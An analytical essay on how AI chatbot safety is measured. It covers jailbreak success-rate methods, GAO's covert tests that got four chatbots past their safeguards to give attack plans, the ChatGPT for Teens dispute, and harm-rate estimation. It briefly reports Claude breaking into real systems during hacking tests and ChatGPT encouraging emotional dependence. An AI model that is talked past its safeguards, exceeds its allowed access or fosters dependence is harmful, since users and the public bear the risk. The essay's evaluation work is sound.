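An attack success rate is often the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, rather than the share of attempts that worked. For example, if the goal is to get instructions for building a phishing website, the tester may count it as achieved if any one of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often don't explain how they combined the results of these attempts, and that the method can differ even within a study.

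Huang and colleagues compared two ways to attack a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. For each request, their method collected 392 answers, eight under each of 49 settings that affect how random the answers are. A scoring model then picked the answer that looked most harmful. The established method got only one answer per request.

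A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The new method might still be better, but we can't tell from the 89% and 31% figures because they measure different things. The established method creates up to 500 variations of each request, so a fairer comparison would have let it try 392 of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings themselves mattered. They ran 100 requests from Huang and colleagues' test set on two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. Most of the apparent benefit of the settings came from trying repeatedly. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less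 likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it raised the chance for some others from almost zero to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also asked whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had given 17 attack methods about 50 attempts at each request but compared them with a single attempt at the unaltered request. On one version of Llama 2, that single attempt succeeded for 31% of requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with its output set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best elaborate attack in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but new attack methods should beat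 simple repetition before anyone calls them more effective.

To make two rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating three things before the test: what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the prompts represent, and the conditions, including the attacker's information and resources. The conditions should also include the number of attempts. Testers should keep every answer and score, because summary figures often aren't enough to recalculate a rate on a different basis. For a deployed chatbot, they could report the failure rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, so that readers can find the figure for a casual or a persistent user.

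### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of four covert tests of widely used chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how, in spring 2026, investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to provide information for planning an attack. Two tests concerned a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm.

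GAO randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios and labeled them A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which product gave which result. The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies.

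*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from public and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised in response to each reply. They would stop once a chatbot had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Each test took less than 12 hours.

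Each result is therefore one success in a long series of messages. It shows what a persistent person might get in a day or two of work, but doesn't measure how likely a single request is to succeed.

#### Who judged the plans viable

GAO itself judged whether information was viable, with advice from specialists. According to Brinsa, it counted information as viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and checked whether suggested materials were available and whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They didn't build a device, and for reasons of safety and time they didn't verify every step.

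According to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, the site visits showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target. A plan can contain such errors and still meet GAO's definition, because an attacker could visit the site and correct them. The definition is much less demanding than a prediction that the attack would succeed.

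The expert checks make this stronger evidence than a test in which a model decides whether an answer looks dangerous. But GAO both ran the tests and decided whether they had succeeded. A second panel could have made the scoring more convincing by grading the plans without knowing their source, alongside some that GAO knew to be unworkable.

#### What the companies replied

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it, according to Mascaro. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, ABC News reported, but only a new test could show whether the same approach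 still works.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, while GAO's single test of ChatGPT succeeded. Both results can be correct because they use different standards and units. OpenAI scored each response against its own rules, and GAO asked whether the information from the whole test was enough for an attack. Three bad answers may be enough for an attacker, and answers that are each acceptable can add up to a dangerous plan. The 325 responses may also include many refusals, which lower the failure rate without making the plan less useful.

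OpenAI compared the responses with its "current" policy. If that policy changed after the tests, the count of three doesn't show how many responses broke the rules in force at the time. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by scoring the responses under both versions.

### Had the safeguards failed?

GAO wrote that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform and that its investigators then got around them using common techniques. News coverage was often blunter. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that guardrails had "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing attack plans. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, also said the safeguards "failed", according to *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-run comparison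 of news reports.

The two descriptions are compatible. The chatbots recognized at least some of the requests as dangerous, but if the safeguards were meant to keep a user from getting a viable plan, they failed as a whole in all four tests. Reporting only that the safeguards triggered would be misleading, since a chatbot that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth has still given the answer. It would be equally misleading to suggest that the chatbots had no working protection, because the ready-made prompts did not work.

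Whether a safeguard failed depends on what it was for and when it acted. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. That was too late to stop the plan, but a suspension can deny an attacker further help. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors, so they can't fairly count as either a success or a failure.

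The tests also don't show how much the safeguards slowed the investigators down. To measure that, GAO would have needed to give a second group of similar investigators the same tasks on versions of the models without safeguards. If the second group had finished in 20 minutes, the safeguards would have delayed an attacker by several hours, but if it had also needed most of a day, the safeguards would have made little difference.

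### What a comparison with web search would add

GAO acknowledged that the information the chatbots provided wasn't new, but argued that they were dangerous because they combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Testing that claim calls for a control group of people working without chatbots, and GAO's summary of its findings doesn't describe one.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people with similar knowledge to two groups. One group could use a chatbot as well as web search, and the other could use only web search, with any AI-written summaries turned off. Both would have the same amount of time, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The difference is often called uplift:

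uplift = share with a viable plan using chatbot and search − share with a viable plan using search alone

Suppose 40% of the chatbot group produced viable plans. The uplift would be 5 percentage points if 35% of the search group did too, but 38 points if only 2% did. GAO's four tests resemble a very small version of the chatbot group, so they are consistent with either result. The experiment should also record how long each plan took, since a chatbot could save an attacker weeks without changing who eventually succeeds.

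Results also depend on the participants' skill. GAO's investigators posed as people with little knowledge of AI, but their own experience may have helped them notice gaps and ask better questions. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A real novice might take longer or fail to recognize a mistake.

Cases of actual misuse don't settle the question either. Authorities say gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, ABC News reported. Those cases show that some attackers use AI, but not whether they would have managed without it.

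The lack of a comparison with what people could do without a chatbot is a serious gap in the claim that chatbots have made attacks easier, but it matters much less for the claim that their safeguards can be bypassed. If a developer's rules forbid helping to plan an attack, a chatbot that helps has broken them, even if the same facts are available in a library.

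## The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Seven weeks later the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until independent tests showed that the protections worked. Three of OpenAI's four main objections involve questions of fact that a better test could answer. The fourth concerns a feature that both sides describe the same way, and they disagree only about what it should do.

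In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced new alerts to parents about eating disorders, a tutoring schedule called Study Hours, and stricter rules against implying that the chatbot has feelings. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media expected parents to take these as promises that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like the child's friend, and won't simply do the homework.

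### How the Institute tested the product

The Institute's testers had already tested ChatGPT's teen accounts that summer, so they could compare the product before and after the launch. They sent about 2,000 prompts between July 13 and August 17, and about 2,000 more between August 25 and September 28. Most accounts had a stated age between 13 and 17.

The main comparison in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* used 390 mental-health prompts. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust that standard to fit the answers. Testers then recorded whether each answer named a hotline, referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental-health professional, pointed to a general medical resource, or encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. The Institute didn't calculate how often its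 graders agreed, which matters little for spotting a hotline number but more for judging whether an answer was clinically sound.

The testers also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, set homework assignments, and ran a separate experiment on parental alerts. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not test voice mode or image generation. Before publishing, the Institute sent OpenAI a draft and corrected some points.

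### What worked and what got worse

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But it sometimes played along when a tester spoke to it as a partner would, for example by asking whether it was cheating. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. This is a better result than in *Safety Not Found*, though that test used different prompts and a different standard. The Institute's clinicians also thought much of the advice was sound.

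The results for the 201 crisis prompts were mixed.

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the 201 answers in each round were independent, the 95% interval for the fall in answers giving a hotline would run from about 1 to 19 percentage points. The three-point fall in answers giving any resource could easily be due to chance. The Institute used this second measure when it said ChatGPT "missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals". The statement is accurate, but ChatGPT had missed 23% before the launch, so most of the problem predated it.

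The overall hotline figure also combines topics with very different results. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of answers about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The figure fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT never named a hotline in answers about eating disorders in either round, though it offered some other resource more often after the launch.

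The answers became about half as long, and those to the repeated mental-health prompts became harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% contained one. A shorter answer may be easier for a distressed teenager to take in, but without a question the chatbot is less likely to detect immediate danger.

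The Institute found almost no change on friendship. ChatGPT told one tester that its favorite color was "Probably deep blue." When another tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." These answers are evidence that the product falls short of OpenAI's own standard, which is that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

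The "unacceptable" rating depends partly on a threshold the Institute set. For each of five severe kinds of harm, the Institute expects ChatGPT to offer a resource in at least 95% of the cases that warrant one. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five. On suicide and self-harm, it offered a resource 88% of the time in both rounds, so the launch did not cause that failure. A reviewer who would accept 88% could give the same answers a milder rating.

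### Zero, two or four alerts

News reports gave different numbers of parental alerts because they described different tests. The Institute's total was four. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) used the figure from one account in its headline, while other coverage led with the experiment on new accounts, which produced no alerts.

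| Test | Accounts | Amount of testing | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on new accounts | More than a dozen free accounts | Conversations from under 5 minutes to an hour | 0 |
| Crisis prompts before launch | One paid account, age 13 | 990 prompts | 2 |
| Crisis prompts after launch | One paid account, age 13 | 450 prompts | 2 |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. Of the two sent before the launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other came three days after. The two sent after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, which is the speed OpenAI aims for.

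Two alerts across 450 prompts does not mean a success rate of 0.4%. The psychiatrists judged that only 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, and some of these concerned conditions, such as psychosis, that OpenAI had not promised to alert parents about. A parent also doesn't need a separate alert for every message. A more useful measure is the share of serious episodes, each perhaps containing dozens of messages, that lead to at least one timely alert, but two accounts are too few to estimate it.

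The experiment on new accounts came closer to measuring that. The testers created four invented teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Before starting any conversation, they linked each new account to a parent's account. They held conversations of under 5, 15, 30 and 45 minutes as each teenager, and hour-long conversations as two of them. Every conversation included an explicit disclosure, and no parent's account received an alert.

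### Were the alerts active?

OpenAI's main objection, reported in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, is that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active, so the alerts on these accounts may not have been on yet. A company representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. The representative said this can take several hours but is often much faster.

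The testers had no obvious way to know this. At the start of August, OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not mention a delay. By late October OpenAI had renamed the page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and added that it may take "up to a few hours" after linking before alerts can be sent. A parent who saw a linked account could reasonably assume, as the testers did, that the alerts were working. OpenAI can be faulted for leaving out that information, but testing the alerts before they are active still can't show how well they work once they are.

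The Institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The Institute's director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that "several" had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. Fowler wrote in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that the testers "also saw failures well beyond that window". According to Gruber (2026), Fowler is the Institute's head of public engagement, so this article is the Institute's own account and not a second source.

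None of these replies says how many accounts were active during their conversations. It also isn't clear how the Institute counted the three hours. If a tester linked the accounts at noon, finished the conversation at 1 p.m. and left the accounts linked until evening, the link would have lasted more than three hours, but the conversation would have ended before the alerts became active.

The number of active accounts matters a great deal, because a test with no alerts limits the alert rate only for accounts that could have produced an alert. The alert rate is the chance that a conversation like the testers' triggers an alert on an active new account. If *n* active accounts produce no alerts, the upper limit on this rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The true number of active accounts is unknown, so the figures below are illustrations.

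| Active accounts, all without an alert | Upper limit on the alert rate | Chance of this result if the alert rate were 50% | Chance of this result if it were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 63% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 22% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

If twelve accounts were active, the alert rate is probably below about 22%. If only three were, it could be as high as about 63%. Even three would cast serious doubt on a system meant to catch nine out of ten such conversations, which would miss all three only once in a thousand tries. A few active accounts are therefore enough to support the Institute's claim that the alerts are unreliable, but it needs many more to show that new accounts almost never produce one.

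These calculations treat the accounts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The accounts shared four scripts, and if OpenAI's system consistently misses one of them, running it on more accounts adds little evidence. A conversation of under five minutes is also a weaker test than an hour-long one.

Eating-disorder alerts were also not available at launch. OpenAI said that day that it planned to add them in the coming weeks (NBC Palm Springs, 2026), and the Institute found that they went live on September 10. Conversations before then could not have triggered an eating-disorder alert, however long the accounts had been linked. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, so the dates of their conversations matter as much as the linking times.

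#### Does an account need a troubled history?

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get no protection when they first disclosed a crisis. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two accounts that produced alerts had more sensitive history than the new ones, but they were also paid accounts, and testers had kept them linked for much longer. The longer link is equally consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

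The dates also suggest that alerts don't require a long account history. The suicide alert after the launch came on August 28, three days after the second round began, so that account could not have built up weeks of history unless testers had already been using it. In *Safety Not Found*, the accounts had been linked for at least a day, and two of the four parents received alerts within a few days of testing. The other two received none, which suggests that activation isn't the only problem.

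A fair retest would use new accounts on which OpenAI has confirmed that alerts are active. Testers could randomly assign each account no history, several weeks of ordinary homework questions, or several weeks of sensitive conversations, and then run the same crisis conversation on all of them. They should also include some conversations that don't warrant an alert, to measure false alarms, and keep checking for several days in case alerts arrive late. If none of the 30 accounts in a group triggered an alert, the true alert rate for that group would probably be below about 10%. Neither side appears to have published such a retest by early December 2026.

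Resolving the dispute might not require a new test. The Institute knows which accounts it used, and OpenAI should be able to tell when alerts became active on each one. If they compared these records, they could publish how many accounts had active alerts without revealing any real teenager's conversations.

### How long does age prediction take?

A teenager who registers as an adult gets the teen settings only if OpenAI's system classifies the user as probably under 18. The Institute's testers tried to trigger the teen settings on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They sometimes said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but no account moved to the teen settings.

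*ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. If so, the test stopped too early to show that prediction had failed. The Institute's warning that these teenagers "may never" get the teen settings goes beyond what a seven-day test can show. The test does support the narrower claim that a 13-year-old who repeatedly states their age can remain on the adult settings for at least a week. Fowler answered that a week is a long time for a child to go without the protections, and OpenAI's objection does not contradict that.

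The two sides also disagree about what happens during the wait. OpenAI says users get added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute saw no change in the safeguards. Testers could check by sending the same sensitive requests on the same day to three kinds of account: one registered to a teenager, one registered to an adult and used like an adult's, and one registered to an adult but used like a teenager's. If OpenAI is right, the third kind should get stricter responses than the second.

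To test the age prediction, testers would need to continue for at least a month and record the day each account switched. Invented teenagers may not be enough, because the signals listed in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* include usage patterns over time, and an adult working through a list of prompts may not reproduce a 13-year-old's patterns even if the messages sound right. Families could volunteer accounts that teenagers already use, with OpenAI's consent and privacy protections. The test should also include adults' accounts, since a system that quickly classified everyone as a child would pass a test that included only teenagers.

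### Did hotline referrals rise or fall?

OpenAI also disputes the finding about hotlines. According to Fried, the company says its larger-scale data show that it displayed hotline resources to under-18 users more often during the period studied. The Institute found that ChatGPT named a hotline in fewer answers to the same 201 prompts, but both claims could be true.

The mix of topics alone could produce the difference. If half of real teenagers' crisis conversations concerned substance use and half concerned suicide or self-harm, the Institute's own results imply that the share of answers with a hotline would have risen from 46% to about 68%, even though hotlines became less common in conversations about suicide. The real mix is surely different, but the example shows why an overall increase would not refute the Institute's results for suicide or depression.

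An increase in displays could also mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT, or that it was offering help to people who didn't need it. The Institute found some sign of unneeded offers. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of those prompts warranted one. OpenAI may also have counted hotline notices that appear on the screen separately from the answer, which the Institute's testers might not have scored.

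OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing, for each topic and week, how many under-18 conversations warranted a hotline and what share of them got one. Outsiders can't calculate that share without OpenAI's usage records. Independent clinicians would need to judge a random sample of conversations, because counting only the hotlines shown would miss cases where ChatGPT should have shown one and didn't. OpenAI could also rerun the Institute's 201 prompts several times each and report the results by topic, which would show whether the fall from 33% to 23% still holds.

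### What else changed between the two rounds

Even if the fall is real, the teen settings may not have caused it. The Institute acknowledges that it ran its two rounds one after the other, so a change to the underlying model between July and September would also have affected the results. OpenAI was changing the parental controls too. An update to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), dated July 13, 2026, the first day of testing, announced wider parental alerts and a way for parents to turn on Study Mode, so there was never a long, stable period to serve as a baseline. OpenAI then added eating-disorder alerts partway through the second round.

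To isolate the effect of the teen settings, OpenAI would have to randomly turn them on or off for test accounts, keep the model the same, and run the prompts on both groups on the same days. Outsiders can't do this, because they can't switch the settings off on a teen account. A parent may not care which change was responsible, since all of them together affect the answers their child gets. The cause matters more to OpenAI, which has to decide what to fix, and to anyone claiming that the new mode made ChatGPT less safe.

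### What should the safeguards do?

OpenAI's fourth objection is that the Institute treated an intended feature as a flaw. During Study Hours, new chats start in Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem with hints and questions. ChatGPT adds the prefix "@study" to the student's message. The Institute found that when the prefix was deleted, which a student could do, ChatGPT gave ordinary answers and completed every assignment. OpenAI told Axios that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers.

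OpenAI and the Institute both describe Study Mode as a default. OpenAI's launch announcement said it would be "on by default" during Study Hours, and the Institute calls it "a default, not a lock". Testing more prompts won't resolve a disagreement about whether parents should have a lock. The Institute also claims that these features will give parents false confidence. That is a factual claim, and the Institute could test it by showing parents the settings page, asking whether their child could leave Study Mode, and counting how many answer incorrectly.

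OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes Quiet Hours as a setting that blocks access to ChatGPT. The Institute found that a teenager could get around the block by changing the time zone on their device. This is a failure by OpenAI's own description, regardless of the disagreement about flexibility.

The dispute over age prediction is also partly about how much evidence the system should require. The Institute thinks that a user who repeatedly says they are 13 should get the teen settings, while OpenAI wants several signals before it decides. A single remark could be a joke or a line of fiction, and acting on it could limit an adult's account by mistake. But the testers also sent messages about school and puberty for a week. An adult whom the system misclassifies can verify their age to get the full product back, while a child whom it misses has no similar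 remedy. This difference suggests that the system should switch an account sooner when a user keeps giving a young age, even if that inconveniences some adults.

OpenAI and the Institute disagree about which conversations should trigger a parental alert. OpenAI promises alerts in "limited" situations, after trained reviewers examine a case, and warns parents that this isn't real-time monitoring. The Institute thinks 15 minutes of explicit conversation about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder should be enough. It points out that some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

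It isn't always obvious whether to alert a parent. One of the teenagers the Institute invented was suicidal and lived with an abusive father, and the messages sent in the experiment included a warning that contacting him would put her in danger. Alerting him might save her life, but it might also expose her to violence. A reviewer might reasonably look for another way to help, but the experiment counted the lack of an alert as a failure. Before a retest, clinicians should decide which conversations warrant an alert to a parent, as they did for hotlines.

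### The Institute's funding

The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among its funders, along with several philanthropists and family foundations. CNN reported that the Institute would start with a budget of $20 million a year and that, according to Common Sense Media, funders would have no say in its research. The Institute states that it has complete editorial independence.

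These ties could bias the work in more than one direction. The money linked to OpenAI, and the California child-safety ballot measure that Common Sense Media (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI in January, give the group reasons to be gentle with the company. The "unacceptable" rating is some evidence that its ties to OpenAI didn't stop it from publishing serious criticism. The tie to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, could bias the group against OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media had rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk" and ChatGPT "high risk", though those ratings would also be expected if Claude were safer. An advocacy group that campaigns for stronger rules may also benefit from alarming findings, whoever pays for its tests.

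Funding is a good reason to look closely at the Institute's choices, such as the 95% threshold and the decision to count the Study Hours exit as a failure. It is much less relevant to whether a particular account received an alert. The Institute could remove most of the doubt about the alerts by publishing, for each account, when testers linked it, when each conversation started and ended, and when any alert arrived.

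## What outside reviewers can see and what only the developer knows

In the dispute over parental alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute knew when its test conversations took place, and OpenAI knew when the alerts on each account became active. Neither could determine alone how many of the tests were valid. Testers with more access to a chatbot can prove more about it, and those with the most access usually work for the developer or have signed a contract with it.

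### What each degree of access can support

Outside reviewers may have access to a public account, the API, a version of the chatbot with some safeguards removed, internal documents and staff they can question, or usage records. Most have only a public account and the API.

| Access | The chatbot can do X | It does X at a certain rate | A safeguard works or fails | One version is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
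| Public account | Yes, for the product | Only for the testers' own prompts | Sometimes, from the visible result | Yes, for products tested side by side |
| API | Yes, for the model | Only for the testers' own prompts, but with larger samples | Not for the app's own protections | Yes, for models |
| Safeguards removed | Yes, for the unprotected model | No | Yes, when testers also have the protected version | Only for what the models could do unprotected |
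| Internal documents and staff | If the developer recorded a case | Reviewers can check the developer's method | Reviewers can learn where it was switched on | Reviewers can learn what changed |
| Usage records | Yes | Yes, for real use, if the scoring is sound | Yes, for cases the developer can identify | Yes, if users and their requests stayed similar |

Suppose a chatbot with safeguards completes 3 of 100 dangerous tasks. Someone with a public account sees only that 3%, but testing a version without safeguards helps to explain it. If the unprotected version completes 60 tasks, the safeguards stopped 57 that the model could otherwise have done. If it completes only 4, the model mostly lacked the ability, and the test shows little about the safeguards.

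Documents can reveal problems that testers would not find by prompting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. A tester with an ordinary account could have sent thousands of prompts in that time without learning of the gap.

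But reviewers who rely on documents can learn only what the developer has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and it disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million, had Claude review those, and found no further cases as serious. The transcripts were mostly records of tests and training, but a search of users' chats can miss cases in the same way.

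### How developers estimate a harm rate from real conversations

Usage records are the only direct evidence of what happens to ordinary users. Nobody can read a billion conversations a week, so a developer has to estimate what they contain.

The developer first defines the kind of conversation it is looking for, such as one in which a user seems to be planning suicide. A classifier then flags conversations that may fit, and people or another model check some of the flags. The share of flagged conversations that really fit the definition is the classifier's precision. Its recall is the share of all fitting conversations that it flags. The developer can then estimate how common such conversations are:

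true share = (share flagged × precision) / recall

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 1 million conversations, and reviewers confirm 400 of them. There are then 500 real cases, or 0.05% of conversations, if the classifier's recall is 80%, but 800 if its recall is only 50%.

Reviewers can easily measure precision by reading the flagged conversations, but recall is much harder to measure. In this example, the classifier missed either 100 or 400 cases among the 999,000 conversations it did not flag. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of those, they would find no missed cases 74% of the time if there were 100 and 30% of the time if there were 400. They are more likely to find some if they read more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, but they may then overlook cases that it came nowhere near flagging.

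So far the developer has estimated only how often a subject comes up. To get a harm rate, reviewers must also judge the chatbot's answers in those conversations and count any harmful answers in other conversations.

### OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) noted that with more than 800 million weekly users, this meant over a million people each week.

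OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure includes implicit signs, so dividing it by the earlier figure would not show how many such messages each person sent. Both figures describe what users wrote, so neither is a harm rate, and ChatGPT may have answered most of these messages well.

OpenAI estimated that its recent safeguards and updated model had reduced the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.05% would be 1.25 million messages. If each got one answer, about 87,500 answers a day would still fall short in the first case and about 4,400 in the second. An answer can also fall short without being harmful,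 for instance if it is supportive but omits a helpline.

In addition to the estimate from real conversations, OpenAI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and clinicians rated answers from the old and new models. The percentages below are reductions in inadequate answers. Those for the automated tests are calculated from the scores OpenAI published.

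| Subject | Real conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the columns needn't match. All three columns show improvement, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

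On the automated test for suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI explained in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT mishandled 9% of real conversations about suicide. The same choice can also make a new model look better than it is, because a model with different weaknesses will score higher on cases chosen for the old model's weaknesses.

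Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable about 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician rated half of the answers undesirable, κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each rated only a fifth undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI published the agreement rates but not how often clinicians rated answers undesirable, so readers cannot calculate κ.

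ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still have such conversations, that is about 1.5 million people a week, but the share may have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, for example, could mean that more users were in distress or that OpenAI had got better at detecting it.

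### What the classifiers miss

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its blocks had missed some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. In a 2026 post about recognizing context in sensitive conversations, it wrote that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages, or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A teenager who asks about medication on Monday and writes a goodbye letter on Thursday might not trigger a classifier that looks at each message separately.

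Such misses make distress look rarer than it is, and they can also make the chatbot's answers look better than they are, because the chatbot is likely to have handled the missed conversations worst. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk and the classifier finds 800 of them. If the chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of those 800 and to 30% of the other 200, then 76 of the 1,000 users, or 7.6%, get a harmful answer. A developer that examined only the flagged conversations would report 2%.

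Developers undercount harm most when they measure it with the same classifier that activates the safeguards, because a case the classifier misses triggers no safeguard and isn't counted. They can reduce this problem by measuring with a separate classifier, having people read some unflagged conversations, and looking at cases that came to light in other ways, such as complaints from parents.

In a footnote to its October 2025 figures, OpenAI acknowledged that finding a useful share of the unsafe conversations meant accepting some false alarms. But it didn't publish the precision or recall behind the 0.15% figure, so readers can't tell whether the true share is likely to be higher or lower.

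### Why outsiders cannot check the estimates

To check OpenAI's estimates or its claim about showing more hotlines to teenagers, an outsider would need a random sample of the conversations, the full definitions, the classifier's error rates and the reviewers' scores.

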